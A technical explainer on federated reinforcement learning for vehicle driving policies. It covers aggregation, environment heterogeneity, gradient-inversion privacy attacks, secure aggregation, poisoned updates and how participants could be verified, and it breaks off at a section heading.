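# Explaining and Assuring Driving Policies Trained Across Many Vehicles by Federated Reinforcement Learning

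## How vehicles train a shared driving policy without pooling their data

Federated reinforcement learning lets several agents train one decision rule together without sharing their experience. In driving, the agents are vehicles and the decision rule is a *policy*, a learned function that maps what a vehicle senses to what it does, such as how hard it brakes. Each vehicle improves its own copy of the policy by trial and error and sends the updated copy to a server. The server merges the copies into one and sends it back to the vehicles. Camera footage and records of routes and near misses stay in the vehicle.

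*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning, a scheme developed at Google for training models on phones without collecting users' photos or messages. The participating devices are called *clients*, and each sends the server an *update*. In reinforcement learning, which is older, a program tries actions and adjusts according to the rewards and penalties it receives, without being told which action was right. Combining the two suits driving because a single car seldom meets a dangerous situation and driving records are private. However, anyone who must vouch for the finished policy cannot look through the records that shaped it. Assurance, the work of showing with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, must therefore rely on information about who took part, what they sent and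 how the policy behaves.

### A car that learns to brake

Suppose a car follows another in a single lane. Ten times a second, it measures the gap $d$ to the car ahead and the closing speed $c$, the rate at which the gap shrinks. It then chooses an acceleration $a$, which is negative for braking. The pair $s=(d,c)$ is the *state* and the acceleration is the *action*. After every action, the car receives a *reward*, a number that the designers define, such as +1 for each step without a collision and −100 for a collision, which ends the run. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*.

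In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained cars on a fuller version of this task. The state has eight numbers because it also includes the vehicle behind and each vehicle's speed and acceleration. The cars can choose any value from 3 m/s² of acceleration to 12 m/s² of braking.

The reward covers a single step, and a car that brakes too late collects +1 right up to the crash. What the car should maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. Ben Elallid, Abouaomar and colleagues (2023), in *Vehicles Control*, write it as

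$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps from now, $T$ marks the end of the episode and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 20 steps ahead takes $100 \times 0.99^{20}$, or about 82, off the return now. The return therefore registers the mistake two seconds before the reward does.

The policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each acceleration in each state, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. Real driving policies are neural networks with many thousands of weights. Two are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose the car draws its acceleration from a bell curve with a spread of 1 m/s² around

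$$\mu_\theta(s) = \theta_1 (d - 20) - \theta_2\, c .$$

The car aims for a gap of 20 m and brakes harder the faster it closes in. With $\theta_2 = 0.50$, a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, it brakes at 2.5 m/s² on average. Without the random spread around that average, the car would never try anything new.

The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the car follows policy $\pi$. The value is high when the gap to a car at the same speed is 60 m, but low under any policy when the gap is 4 m and the closing speed is 10 m/s, because avoiding a collision would take 12.5 m/s² of braking, more than the car can do. The related function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the car first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. The difference $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, called the *advantage*, measures how much better an action is than the policy's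 usual behaviour in that state.

Learning means changing $\theta$ so that actions with a positive advantage become likelier. The *policy gradient* gives the direction of the change. Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning Federated Learning*, set out the standard form, which with the advantage in it reads

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

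where $J$ is the expected return. In the example, suppose the car happens to brake at 3.5 m/s² instead of 2.5 and the return comes out 10 higher than the value function predicted. The derivative of $\log \pi_\theta$ with respect to $\theta_2$ is $(a-\mu)(-c) = (-1)(-5) = 5$. Multiplied by the advantage that makes 50, and with a learning rate of 0.001 the weight $\theta_2$ rises from 0.50 to 0.55. In the same state the car now brakes at 2.75 m/s² on average. A single sample like this is noisy (perhaps the driver ahead just happened to speed up), so training averages over many trajectories.

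Several of the driving studies below use a variant called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). It trains two networks, an actor that outputs the acceleration and a critic that estimates $Q$, and adjusts the actor to output actions with a higher estimated $Q$.

### One round of training

So far there is only one car. Federated training adds a server and repeats the following round, which Zhang, Fang and colleagues lay out in three steps:

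1. The server sends the current global policy, with weights $\theta_t$, to the clients. Every car starts the round from the same weights.
2. Each car drives with that policy, records its trajectories and applies the policy gradient to them. Car $k$ ends up with weights $\theta^k_{t+1}$ of its own. It sends these, or the gradient it has computed, to the server and keeps the trajectories.
3. The server combines the updates into a new global policy, a step called *aggregation*, and the next round begins.

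The simplest aggregation rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, from McMahan and colleagues:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \theta^k_{t+1}, \qquad n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k .$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients and $n_k$ the amount of data that client $k$ trained on. Ben Elallid and colleagues count episodes.

Suppose three cars start from $\theta_2 = 0.50$. Car A drives 100 episodes on a motorway and returns 0.60. Car B drives 300 episodes on wet city streets and returns 0.90. Car C drives 100 episodes in a quiet suburb and returns 0.40. The server computes the weighted average $(100 \times 0.60 + 300 \times 0.90 + 100 \times 0.40)/500 = 0.74$. At a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, all three cars then brake at 3.7 m/s², including car C, which would have braked at 2.0 m/s² using the value it learned alone. With equal weights, the average would have been 0.63 and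 the braking 3.2 m/s². The choice of $n_k$ therefore affects how much each car's roads influence the shared policy, and if the roads differ enough, the average may suit none of them.

In a linear formula with two weights, averaging the weights also averages the behaviour. This is not true of neural networks, and the average of two good networks can be a very bad one. McMahan and colleagues showed this by training two networks on separate sets of 600 images of handwritten digits and averaging their weights. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random weights, but better than either network alone when they had started from the same weights. This is why every vehicle must begin each round from the same policy in step 1.

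Whether clients send weights or gradients makes no difference if each takes exactly one learning step per round, because the average of the new weights then equals the old weights plus the averaged step. The results differ once clients take many steps between uploads, as they do in FedAvg to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with a single step per round. *AVDDPG* (Boin, Lei and Yang, 2022) compared the two methods for cars that follow one another in a platoon, with the errors in gap and speed as part of the state. The choice hardly mattered when the averaging was between platoons. Within one platoon, averaging weights gave an average reward of −2.65 (closer to zero is better) and averaging gradients gave −4.53, worse than the −3.44 of cars that shared nothing. One of only four training runs accounts for much of that gap, so the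 result is suggestive at best.

A server that waits for every client goes at the pace of the slowest, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes as the "straggler problem". If cars instead fetch and send policies at any time, some local training is wasted, because a car may overwrite its weights with an average that the server computed before the car's latest learning. In *Federated Learning Based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Extreme Scenarios*, Zhang, Hou and Ho (2025) found that, with a budget of 10,000 time steps, averaging every 2,000 steps earned the highest reward, and much shorter or longer intervals earned less.

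Keeping trajectories on the vehicle does not make the exchange of updates perfectly private. McMahan and colleagues note that an update contains no more information than the data behind it, and usually far less, but that an attacker can sometimes recover individual training examples from an update.

### Why labelled data are an easier case

Most research on federated learning concerns labelled data, such as images with the name of what they show or camera frames with the steering angle a human chose. In this setting, each client holds a fixed dataset. For example, the model's predictions do not change the images stored on a phone.

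A braking policy affects the data it learns from. A car with $\theta_2 = 0.74$ keeps a different distance from one with $\theta_2 = 0.50$ and so meets different states. After some rounds of successful training, the car rarely comes within 10 m of anyone, so its records contain fewer and fewer of the close calls it could learn the most from. Aggregation also affects the data. When car C receives weights shaped by car B's driving on wet streets, car C drives differently and gathers different data for the next round. A bad update therefore affects both the current average and what every car experiences afterwards, which is part of what makes *poisoning*, the deliberate sending of false updates, attractive to an attacker.

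Rewards also come late. The −100 arrives at the moment of the crash and doesn't show which one of the last 20 actions caused it, so the gradient that a car computes from a handful of trajectories is erratic. Zhang, Fang and colleagues make it more stable with variance reduction, in which the server itself samples some extra trajectories and uses them to correct the update.

*Beyond Easy Clients* (2026) explains that the clients' environments also differ, so the same action has different consequences for different clients. In supervised federated learning, by contrast, clients differ because their datasets do. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² on ice learns something different from a car that does so on dry asphalt, even in the same state. All this weakens the mathematical guarantees. The strongest guarantee that Zhang, Fang and colleagues offer for their own method is convergence towards a stationary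 point, where the gradient is close to zero, and the policy at that point may not brake safely.

### Training together is not driving together

Federated reinforcement learning is easily confused with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents act in one shared environment and learn to deal with each other. Cheruiyot and colleagues treat federated learning as a branch of that wider field in which a centre coordinates agents that learn about an environment together. They distinguish it from settings where agents cooperate peer to peer or have competing interests. Boin and colleagues separate federated from multi-agent learning more sharply. In the usual, "horizontal" form of federated reinforcement learning, each agent has an isolated environment, and its actions do not affect the others.

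The braking task fits that description. Cars A, B and C never meet in training, and the vehicle ahead is part of the environment, like the road surface. If two of the cars had to negotiate a merge while both were still learning, each would have to adapt to the other's changing behavior. That would be a multi-agent problem whether or not a server averaged their weights. Cars deployed with one shared policy do have to negotiate with each other on the road, so tests would have to cover the interactions that training in isolation leaves out.

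Some systems share both traffic information and model weights. *PALCAS* (Ibork, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a lane-change adviser for a 2.4 km stretch of motorway, split into three segments. Its clients are roadside units rather than cars. Each unit directs the connected vehicles in its segment, exchanges traffic information with neighbouring units, and periodically sends its weights to a server for FedAvg.

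### Driving studies from 2019 to 2026

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, made an early attempt with real hardware. Three remote-controlled model cars learned to steer around obstacles on an indoor track, using distance readings from a laser scanner. A fourth participant drove in AirSim, Microsoft's simulator for cars and drones. Because the model cars and the simulated car differed in scale, the researchers first converted all distances and steering commands to a common range, which is the "transfer" in the title. The server averaged the four policies every two minutes. On a harder track, over 50 laps each, the three model cars had a total of 73 collisions after each training alone, 53 after training with each other and 41 when the simulated car also took part in training.

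In *A Selective Federated Reinforcement Learning Strategy for Autonomous Driving*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) have the server choose which vehicles take part, based on their reputation, the quality of their local models and the time an upload would take. Later studies have mostly varied the task, and the traffic simulator SUMO has become the usual test environment.

| Study | Task | Clients and setting | Main result |
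|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Steering around obstacles | Three model cars and AirSim | On average 42% fewer collisions per car than after training alone |
| Boin and colleagues | Keeping the gap in a platoon | Two platoons of two cars, custom simulation | Average reward −2.84 with weights shared between platoons, −3.67 without sharing |
| Fu and colleagues | Collision avoidance | Selected connected vehicles, simulation | More accurate models and more efficient learning, with less communication |
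| Ben Elallid and colleagues | Acceleration in city traffic | Ten cars, SUMO with a map of Meknes | Shared policy avoided collisions; local policy collided in every episode |
| Zhang, Hou and Ho | Crossing a junction with failed traffic lights | Three cars (left, straight, right), SUMO | Reached a set reward after 4,593 steps, against 6,068 for separate and 9,841 for central training |
| Ibork and colleagues | Lane-change advice | Three roadside units, SUMO and Eclipse MOSAIC | 2.45% of connected vehicles in collisions, against 10.00% without federation |
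| Zhang, Fang and colleagues | Braking and following on a motorway | Ten agents, SUMO and CARLA with data from a Baltimore highway | 82.62% of test scenarios without a collision, against 73.45% for a single agent |

The results of all seven studies favour federation, but the comparisons somewhat overstate its advantage. Most compare a policy that draws on several cars' driving with one that draws on a single car's, and more experience would help with or without federation. In the Meknes study, the local policy was also easy to beat because it crashed in every episode. Only two of the studies make the harder comparison, with central training on pooled data. Zhang, Hou and Ho report that federation did clearly better, but their central baseline was a single agent that had to learn all three manoeuvres. If each federated car had its own 10,000 steps, as the set-up suggests, the shared policy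 was also trained on three times as much experience. Ibork and colleagues found that federation did better than a central controller when 60% of the vehicles were connected (2.45% against 3.05% in collisions) but worse at every lower share they tried.

Other design choices can matter more than the sharing. When Ibork and colleagues removed the part of the reward that steers vehicles towards their exits in good time, the collision figure rose to 26.32%, well above the 10.00% without federation. In the motorway study, variance reduction raised a single agent from 73.45% to 89.46%, a larger gain than from federation alone. Combining the two reached 100% in a validation of more than 50,000 simulated scenarios. This is a strong result for the braking task in simulation, but it came partly from extra trajectories that the server generated itself, which requires a good simulator.

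### What happens on public roads

None of these policies drove a full-size car in traffic. The nearest thing to physical evidence is still the three model cars of 2019.

Industry uses federated learning for vehicles in another form. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes a platform that had been in production for over a year and had produced about a dozen models. The models recognise traffic lights and road signs, detect obstacles by radar, find the path ahead and predict where other road users will go. The motive is legal as much as technical, because data-protection laws in China, the European Union and elsewhere restrict the export of driving data. The platform's two clients are training systems rather than cars, and they hold data from different countries. The server takes updates from one client at a time instead of averaging them.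 NVIDIA mentions no reinforcement learning. Training in the vehicles themselves is hard even for perception, and Cherukuri, Sha and Huang (2025), in *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, still call real-world deployment challenging.

Federated *imitation* learning comes closer to a driving policy and is easy to mistake for federated reinforcement learning. Its clients hold recordings of what a driver saw and did, and the model learns to reproduce the driver's actions. *Lightweight Temporal Transformer Decomposition for Federated Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains models to predict steering angles from camera images and merges them on the server with FedAvg. In *FedE2E*, Lian and López (2026) had clients upload a trained model once, then distilled the uploads into a single network that steers, brakes and accelerates. They tested this network by letting it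 drive in the CARLA simulator, on the grounds that a small error in predicted steering reveals little about how errors build up once the car acts on its own predictions. It completed 24.7% of the test routes successfully. Such systems output driving actions, but they train on fixed recordings, without rewards or exploration, so they avoid most of the difficulties that arise when a policy learns from experience it generates itself.

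None of these published cases shows a manufacturer training a driving policy by federated reinforcement learning on public roads. It is not known whether any manufacturer does so without publishing it.

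## What has to be trusted, and why distributed training hides it

A rider who has taken 50 uneventful trips in a driverless car will probably trust it, but those trips are weak evidence that the car deserves that trust. A policy that crashes once in every hundred trips still gives a rider 50 uneventful ones in a row about 60% of the time. *Trust* is the willingness to rely on something. Assurance deals with *trustworthiness*, which is whether that reliance is warranted. *Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Tariq, Serhani and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes trust as the state of someone who accepts a risk without monitoring, and relates trustworthiness to the attributes of whatever that person relies on.

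"This policy can be trusted" bundles at least five claims, and different people need different ones.

| Claim | Who needs it most | Evidence that bears on it | Why it is hard to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: every participant is an authorised car in working order | Manufacturer, other participants | Certificates, sensor checks, repair records | A certificate identifies the car but does not cover worn brakes or a dirty sensor |
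| Updates: each one results from the agreed training on real driving | Manufacturer, other participants | Trajectories, the update itself, proofs of training | Trajectories stay in the car, and encryption may hide the update |
| Server: it combines updates by the agreed rule, and its operator does not spy on participants | Participants, regulator | Aggregation that outsiders can check, logs that nobody can alter | Each participant sees only its own update and the result |
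| Global policy: it drives safely in the conditions of its approval | Rider, regulator, manufacturer | Driving tests, safety limits, accident records | A good average can hide failure on some participants' roads |
| Explanations: they reflect what the policy computes | Crash investigator, regulator | Tests of faithfulness on recorded driving | The server has no driving records, and cars may disagree about which inputs matter |

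The claims can hold or fail separately. Honest cars with good sensors can produce a policy that drives into obstacles, and a policy can be safe even if one car sent a bad update, because averaging can make that update's effect negligible. A rider needs only the claim about the policy, but a crash investigator needs nearly all of them to find out why the car braked late, what in its training led to that, and whether other cars with the same policy would do it too.

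Testing the finished policy does not replace evidence about how it was trained, because tests cover only the situations that testers thought of, and every round of training produces a new policy to test. Evidence about the vehicles and their updates matters most for behaviour that tests are unlikely to trigger.

### When honest vehicles disagree

Differences between the environments in which the vehicles train can undermine the claim about the global policy even if every participant is honest. They also weaken the claim about updates, since an unusual update may come from a faulty car or from an unusual road.

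Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2025), in *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments*, measure it as

$$\varepsilon_P=\max_{s,a}\,\max_{c,c'}\,\lVert P_c(\cdot\mid s,a)-P_{c'}(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1 ,$$

where $P_c(\cdot\mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state when client $c$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose that braking at 4 m/s² keeps the gap above 10 m with probability 0.9 on dry asphalt and 0.4 on ice. The difference for that state and action is $|0.9-0.4|+|0.1-0.6|=1.0$, on a scale from 0 to 2. Differences in reward matter less. If only the rewards differ, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with the average reward.

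Suppose two cars approach an obstacle in the middle of the road. The policy outputs a steering value from −1 (left) to +1 (right). One car has learned to pass on the left and outputs −1, the other has learned to pass on the right and outputs +1, and both pass safely. If the policy is simple enough that averaging the two cars' weights also averages their outputs, the shared policy outputs 0 and drives straight into the obstacle.

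This can happen in two ways, which call for different remedies. In the first, both sides of the obstacle are free on both cars' roads, so either habit would work for both cars and only the averaging causes the problem. Starting each round from a shared policy helps here. Suppose the return for steering value $u$ is $-(u^2-1)^2$, which has peaks at −1 and +1 and a dip at 0. If both cars start the round at $u=0.2$, the slope is $4u(1-u^2)=0.77$ for both, so both move to the right and their average does too.

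The help has limits. Close to $u=0$ the slope is almost flat, and a few lucky passes on the left can send one car the other way. The longer the cars then train alone, the further apart their policies get, a problem that *Finite-Time Analysis of On-Policy Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls client drift. In the analysis by Labbi and colleagues, doubling the number of local steps per round doubles the expected progress but multiplies the bound on the drift error by eight. In a related bound from *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (2022), the guaranteed gain per round falls as the local policies move away from their average.

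In the other case, the free side differs between the two cars' roads, and the state does not show which side is free. A common starting point cannot help, because the two cars' experience trains the policy toward opposite sides in every round. Suppose a car that picks the blocked side can stop and try again, passing earns a reward of 1, and each further attempt multiplies the reward by 0.95. A policy that always goes left earns 1 for one car and 0 for the other, an average of 0.5. A policy that tosses a coin at every attempt earns $0.5/(1-0.5\times0.95)\approx0.95$ for both. A policy that remembers its last attempt and switches sides earns 1 for one car and 0.95 for the other, an average of 0.975.

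Labbi and colleagues prove more generally that when environments differ, the best shared policy without memory may have to be random, and that one with memory can do better still. A single learner in one such environment always has an optimal policy that needs neither randomness nor memory. If a car that picks the wrong side collides instead of getting a second attempt, choosing by coin toss makes it crash half the time, and an investigator who asks why it went left would learn that it was chance. A better remedy is to add the free width on each side to the state, so that the two cars no longer receive the same input when they should act differently.

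More cars do not remove the disagreement either. For a variant that rewards some randomness, the shortfall from the best average return after $R$ rounds with $M$ clients is, up to constants and some further terms, at most

$$\Big(1-\tfrac{\eta H\mu}{2}\Big)^{R}\big(J^\star-J(\theta_0)\big)+\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}+\frac{\eta L\sigma^2}{M\mu}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $H$ is the number of local steps, $\sigma$ is the noise in the gradients, and $\mu$ and $L$ describe the shape of the return. More rounds shrink the first term and more clients shrink the last. The middle term depends on $\zeta$, the largest gap between one client's gradient and the average gradient, and does not shrink with more rounds or clients. The proof covers small problems with a separate weight for each state and action, so it is at most a guide for neural networks.

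### Remedies tested on simulated robots

*Beyond Easy Clients* deals with clients that have stopped learning. A robot in an empty room soon masters it, yet FedAvg keeps counting its update as much as that of a robot still struggling among obstacles. With the proposed rule, FedDIA, each client measures the return of the global policy in its own environment before local training and the return of its own policy afterwards. The server scales the improvement to a number $c^I$ between 0 and 1, and turns a low starting return into a high difficulty $c^D$, also between 0 and 1. Client $i$ then gets the weight

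$$w_i=\frac{e^{\,\text{score}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,\text{score}_j}},\qquad \text{score}_i=c^I_i\,(1+c^D_i).$$

Eight simulated wheeled robots trained this way, four in empty arenas and four among pillars. Their shared FedDIA policy reached the goal in 75.5% of runs across five layouts, compared with 68.7% for FedAvg. Weighting clients by their raw return gave only 57.9%, because robots in easy rooms earn high returns and so get more weight. A single robot that trained alone among randomly placed pillars scored 68.8%, about as well as the eight robots with FedAvg. It did worse than they did in a warehouse and a furnished room, where none of the robots had trained. The FedDIA policy still collided in 20.6% of the warehouse runs.

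FedDIA also coped with a broken robot. When the researchers replaced one client's actions with random ones, FedDIA's success rate stayed at 75.6%, while FedAvg's fell to 55.0%. But that client reported its returns honestly. A client that lies can claim a very low return before training and a very high one after it. Its score then becomes 2, the scaling pushes the other seven towards 0, and its weight rises from one eighth to $e^2/(e^2+7)$, or 51%. FedDIA therefore improves the global policy by relying more on clients' unverified claims about their updates.

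Pang, Ni and Zhong (2025), in *Personalized Observation Normalization for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Simulation Environments with Heterogeneity*, start from the inputs. A car that sees widely varying gaps learns small weights for them, and one that sees little variation learns large weights, so averaging mixes networks that work on different scales. Their remedy is for each client to subtract its own running mean from every input and divide by its own standard deviation. The researchers tested three agents each on three simulated walking or running robots whose limb lengths differed between agents:

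| Average best return | Trained alone | FedAvg | FedAvg with personal normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,923 | 2,239 | 3,938 |
| Ant | 2,168 | 3,370 | 4,354 |
| Walker2d | 2,304 | 2,931 | 3,532 |

Averaging the means and deviations across agents made training unstable. The gains are large, but the agents trained alone had no normalisation, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from normalising and how much from sharing.

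Personal normalisation also changes what an assessor has to approve, because a test of the shared weights alone would not establish how a particular car brakes. If a city car's gaps average 10 m with a standard deviation of 5 m, and a motorway car's average 60 m with a standard deviation of 20 m, a gap of 20 m becomes +2 in the city car and −2 in the motorway car. The same weights then treat that gap as unusually long in the city car and unusually short in the motorway car.

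*Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning Using Wasserstein Barycenters* (Pereira and Amini, 2025) replaces the server's arithmetic mean with a *Wasserstein barycentre*, a kind of average that preserves shape. Mixing two bell curves centred on −1 and +1 gives a curve with two humps, while their barycentre is one bell curve centred on 0. The server treats each layer's weights as a distribution and averages them this way. The method was tested on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with a different pole length for each client. It did better than FedAvg early on, but FedAvg caught up by about episode 450 of 600, and both eventually balanced the pole for the maximum time. The barycentre takes longer to compute, so Pereira and Amini suggest switching to FedAvg later in training. The method does not resolve the steering conflict. If the server applied the barycentre to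 steering choices instead of weights, it would produce a single hump at 0, which would steer the car straight at the obstacle.

None of the three remedies has a driving test behind it.

### What an update gives away

Trajectories that stay in the car are private only if nobody can work them out from the updates. He and Anle (2025), in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, recovered states, actions and rewards from uploaded gradients. The attacker, who may be the server's operator, has the current network and one client's gradient. They make up a transition (a state, an action, a reward and the next state), compute its gradient and adjust the transition until the two gradients match.

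In reinforcement learning, an attacker's guess can match the gradient and still be wrong, because the gradient depends on the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, which different rewards and next states can produce. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 followed by a state worth 50 gives the same target, 50.5, as a reward of 0 followed by a state worth 51.01. He and Anle therefore penalise guesses with atypical states, impossible rewards or a next state that could not follow from the action. This requires some knowledge of the environment, but data equal to 0.3% of the training set was enough.

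The attack worked on a simulated car-racing game with images as input, where it recovered the scenes more accurately than four attacks designed for supervised learning. Against a camera-based driving policy, it could recover pictures of places the car has been. Averaging the gradient over more transitions makes recovery harder. In the video game Pong, the attack often failed with more than three transitions per gradient, but for Hopper, a one-legged robot whose state is a few numbers, the error was still small with ten. The braking state in the motorway study, which has eight numbers, is more like Hopper's. However, a FedAvg client uploads the result of many learning steps, which is harder to attack than a gradient from ten transitions. The attack also uses the value network's gradient, which some systems, such as FedDIA, never upload.

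Adding random noise to the gradient protects the data but degrades the policy. With almost no noise, the Hopper policy earned a return of 95.5 and the attacker recovered 81% of the actions. At a noise variance of 0.001, the return fell to 73.5 and the attacker recovered 63%. At 0.01, the attacker recovered only 10%, but the return fell to 35. A simple form of encryption kept the return at 93.7 and caused a larger reconstruction error than the strongest noise.

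### Hiding the updates from the server

*Secure aggregation* lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) described an early version. In the braking example, cars A, B and C learned weights of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.40, written here as 60, 90 and 40. Each pair of cars agrees on a secret random number, which one car adds to its weight and the other subtracts, with results wrapping around at 1,000 as a clock does at 12. In this example, the numbers are 317 for A and B, 542 for A and C, and 208 for B and C.

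- A sends $60+317+542=919$.
- B sends $90-317+208=-19$, which wraps to 981.
- C sends $40-542-208=-710$, which wraps to 290.

Each number alone looks random to the server. Their sum is 2,190, which wraps to 190, the same as $60+90+40$. Dividing by three gives the unweighted average of 0.63.

If C loses its connection before sending, its secret numbers no longer cancel. The cars therefore give each other pieces of their secrets in advance, so that the remaining cars can jointly reconstruct and remove C's numbers. A dishonest server could exploit this by receiving C's message, declaring C lost and asking for the pieces. To prevent this, each car adds another random number of its own. For any car, the others reveal either the pieces of its shared numbers or the pieces of its own number, never both. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that this protection assumes the server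 gives every car the same list of dropouts. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) reports that a practical protocol of this kind less than doubles the communication and tolerates the loss of a third of the devices.

Secure aggregation also prevents anyone from inspecting an individual update. If car C sends 0 instead of 40, the sum is 150 and the average is 0.50. At a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, all three cars now brake at 2.5 m/s² instead of 3.2. The server cannot tell that anything is wrong, or which car caused it. The usual filters for hostile updates need to compare individual updates, and *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that designers of these filters typically assume access to raw or lightly processed updates. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption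 for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) says it remains unclear whether such filters can work with existing secure aggregation.

This problem has partial solutions. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes one system that computes similarities between encrypted updates and another, FedGT, that borrows from group testing. In group testing, the server would see sums for several overlapping groups of cars, and a car would be suspected if all its groups looked wrong. Smaller groups make it easier to find the culprit but reveal more about each member.

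In *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), each client attaches a cryptographic proof that its hidden update stays within a size limit. One aggregation takes three rounds of messages regardless of the number of clients, compared with 9 to 13 rounds for 1,000 clients in the best earlier protocol with similar guarantees, but each client does about 1.6 times as much computation. These figures assume that at most 5% of clients drop out, which may be optimistic for cars that pass through tunnels and out of radio range. The proof stops a car from sending an update large enough to swamp all the others, but car C's zero would pass because it is within any size limit.

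*Constrained Federated Reinforcement Learning for Secure Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing* (Wang, Esgin and Goudarzi, 2026) uses *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The policy it trains does not drive the car, but decides whether the car should run a computation on board or send it to a roadside server. All the security measures together added 6.4% overhead. The roadside servers see only encrypted weights, so the need for trust shifts from them to a single central aggregator, which holds the only decryption key and could read a car's weights if it obtained that car's encrypted upload.

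### Proving that a vehicle trained as claimed

The cars in that system also sign everything they send. A valid signature shows that an enrolled car sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not how the car arrived at the numbers. Tariq and colleagues ask of any federated system whether a client really trained its model on its own local data, and there are two main proposals for answering this question.

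Trusted hardware could let a manufacturer check which program a car ran before accepting its update. Some processors have a sealed area that runs a program out of reach of the rest of the computer, then signs a statement identifying that program. But every car would need such a chip, the sealed area adds overhead, and everyone has to trust the chip's maker. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from these processors.

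The other is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which mathematically certifies that a computation was done correctly without revealing its input data. The car would publish a digital seal of its trajectories, then prove that the agreed algorithm turns the old weights and the sealed trajectories into the new weights. Such proofs take far more computation than the work they certify. Even the small steering network in *Beyond Easy Clients*, with about 98,000 weights, needs about 300 million multiplications for one learning step on a batch of 1,024 samples, and a round contains many such steps. Ma and colleagues keep the computation manageable by having clients prove only simple linear arithmetic and the size limit. Neither their factor of 1.6 nor the 6.4% of Wang and colleagues includes any proof of training.

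A spot check would be an alternative that takes less computation. The car would log its learning steps, and an auditor would rerun a few of them. But the auditor would then see the trajectories, which federated training was meant to keep on the car.

Even a perfect proof would cover only the computation. A car can run the agreed program on forged sensor readings, or on genuine ones that it collected by circling an empty car park. Signed sensor data would make forgery harder, but it would not help with a car that is broken like the robot in the FedDIA test. Such a car can follow the training procedure exactly, record genuine readings and still send an update that harms the policy.

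### Tracing a behaviour back to its source

Participants also need a way to check the server. A dishonest operator could return a wrong result or, as Tariq and colleagues warn, substitute a simpler, less accurate model to save computing costs. Participants would struggle to notice because none of them knows the others' updates. A strict definition of secure aggregation requires that clients can detect a false result, and *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) reports growing emphasis on methods for doing so. Armadillo does not meet this requirement. It assumes that the server follows the protocol, though its operator may be curious about the data.

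After a crash, investigators will also want to know whose driving a behaviour came from. For one round of the braking example, this is easy to calculate, because the shared weight of 0.74 is the sum of 0.12 from car A, 0.54 from car B and 0.08 from car C. All three cars start the next round from 0.74. If car C then learns little and returns 0.73, the server records this as C's contribution, although most of it came from B's driving on wet streets. After hundreds of rounds, there may be no clear way to trace a behaviour to particular cars, and with secure aggregation even the first round's breakdown is unavailable.

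The *Shapley value*, a standard way to divide credit, averages how much a client adds to every possible group of the others. For ten cars, an exact calculation involves 1,024 groups, and in reinforcement learning each group would have to drive and train afresh, because its policy would have led it into different situations. A tamper-proof log of global policies, which Tariq and colleagues list among the goals of a trustworthy system, takes far less work. An investigator can use it to establish which version was running and in which round a behaviour first appeared. To find out which car's experience caused the behaviour, the investigator would also need the trajectories and individual updates. Before training starts, the manufacturer would have to arrange for cars to keep these, and participants would have to accept that someone may later read them.

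## Using explanations to choose which vehicles take part

A manufacturer with a thousand connected cars does not need all of them in every round of training. Using only ten reduces radio traffic and lets the manufacturer leave out cars it has reason to doubt. Gaith Rjoub, Jamal Bentahar and Omar Abdel Wahab proposed basing the choice partly on explanations. Software identifies which inputs matter to a model, and the result is used in calculating a trust score for each vehicle. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the scores to choose which vehicles take part.

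In this line of work, reinforcement learning trains the component that chooses which cars take part in each training round, and explanations help guide that choice. At most, these explanations help to establish why a particular car took part in a particular round, not why a car braked late. That is useful for tracing a behaviour to its source.

### A reinforcement learner that picks participants

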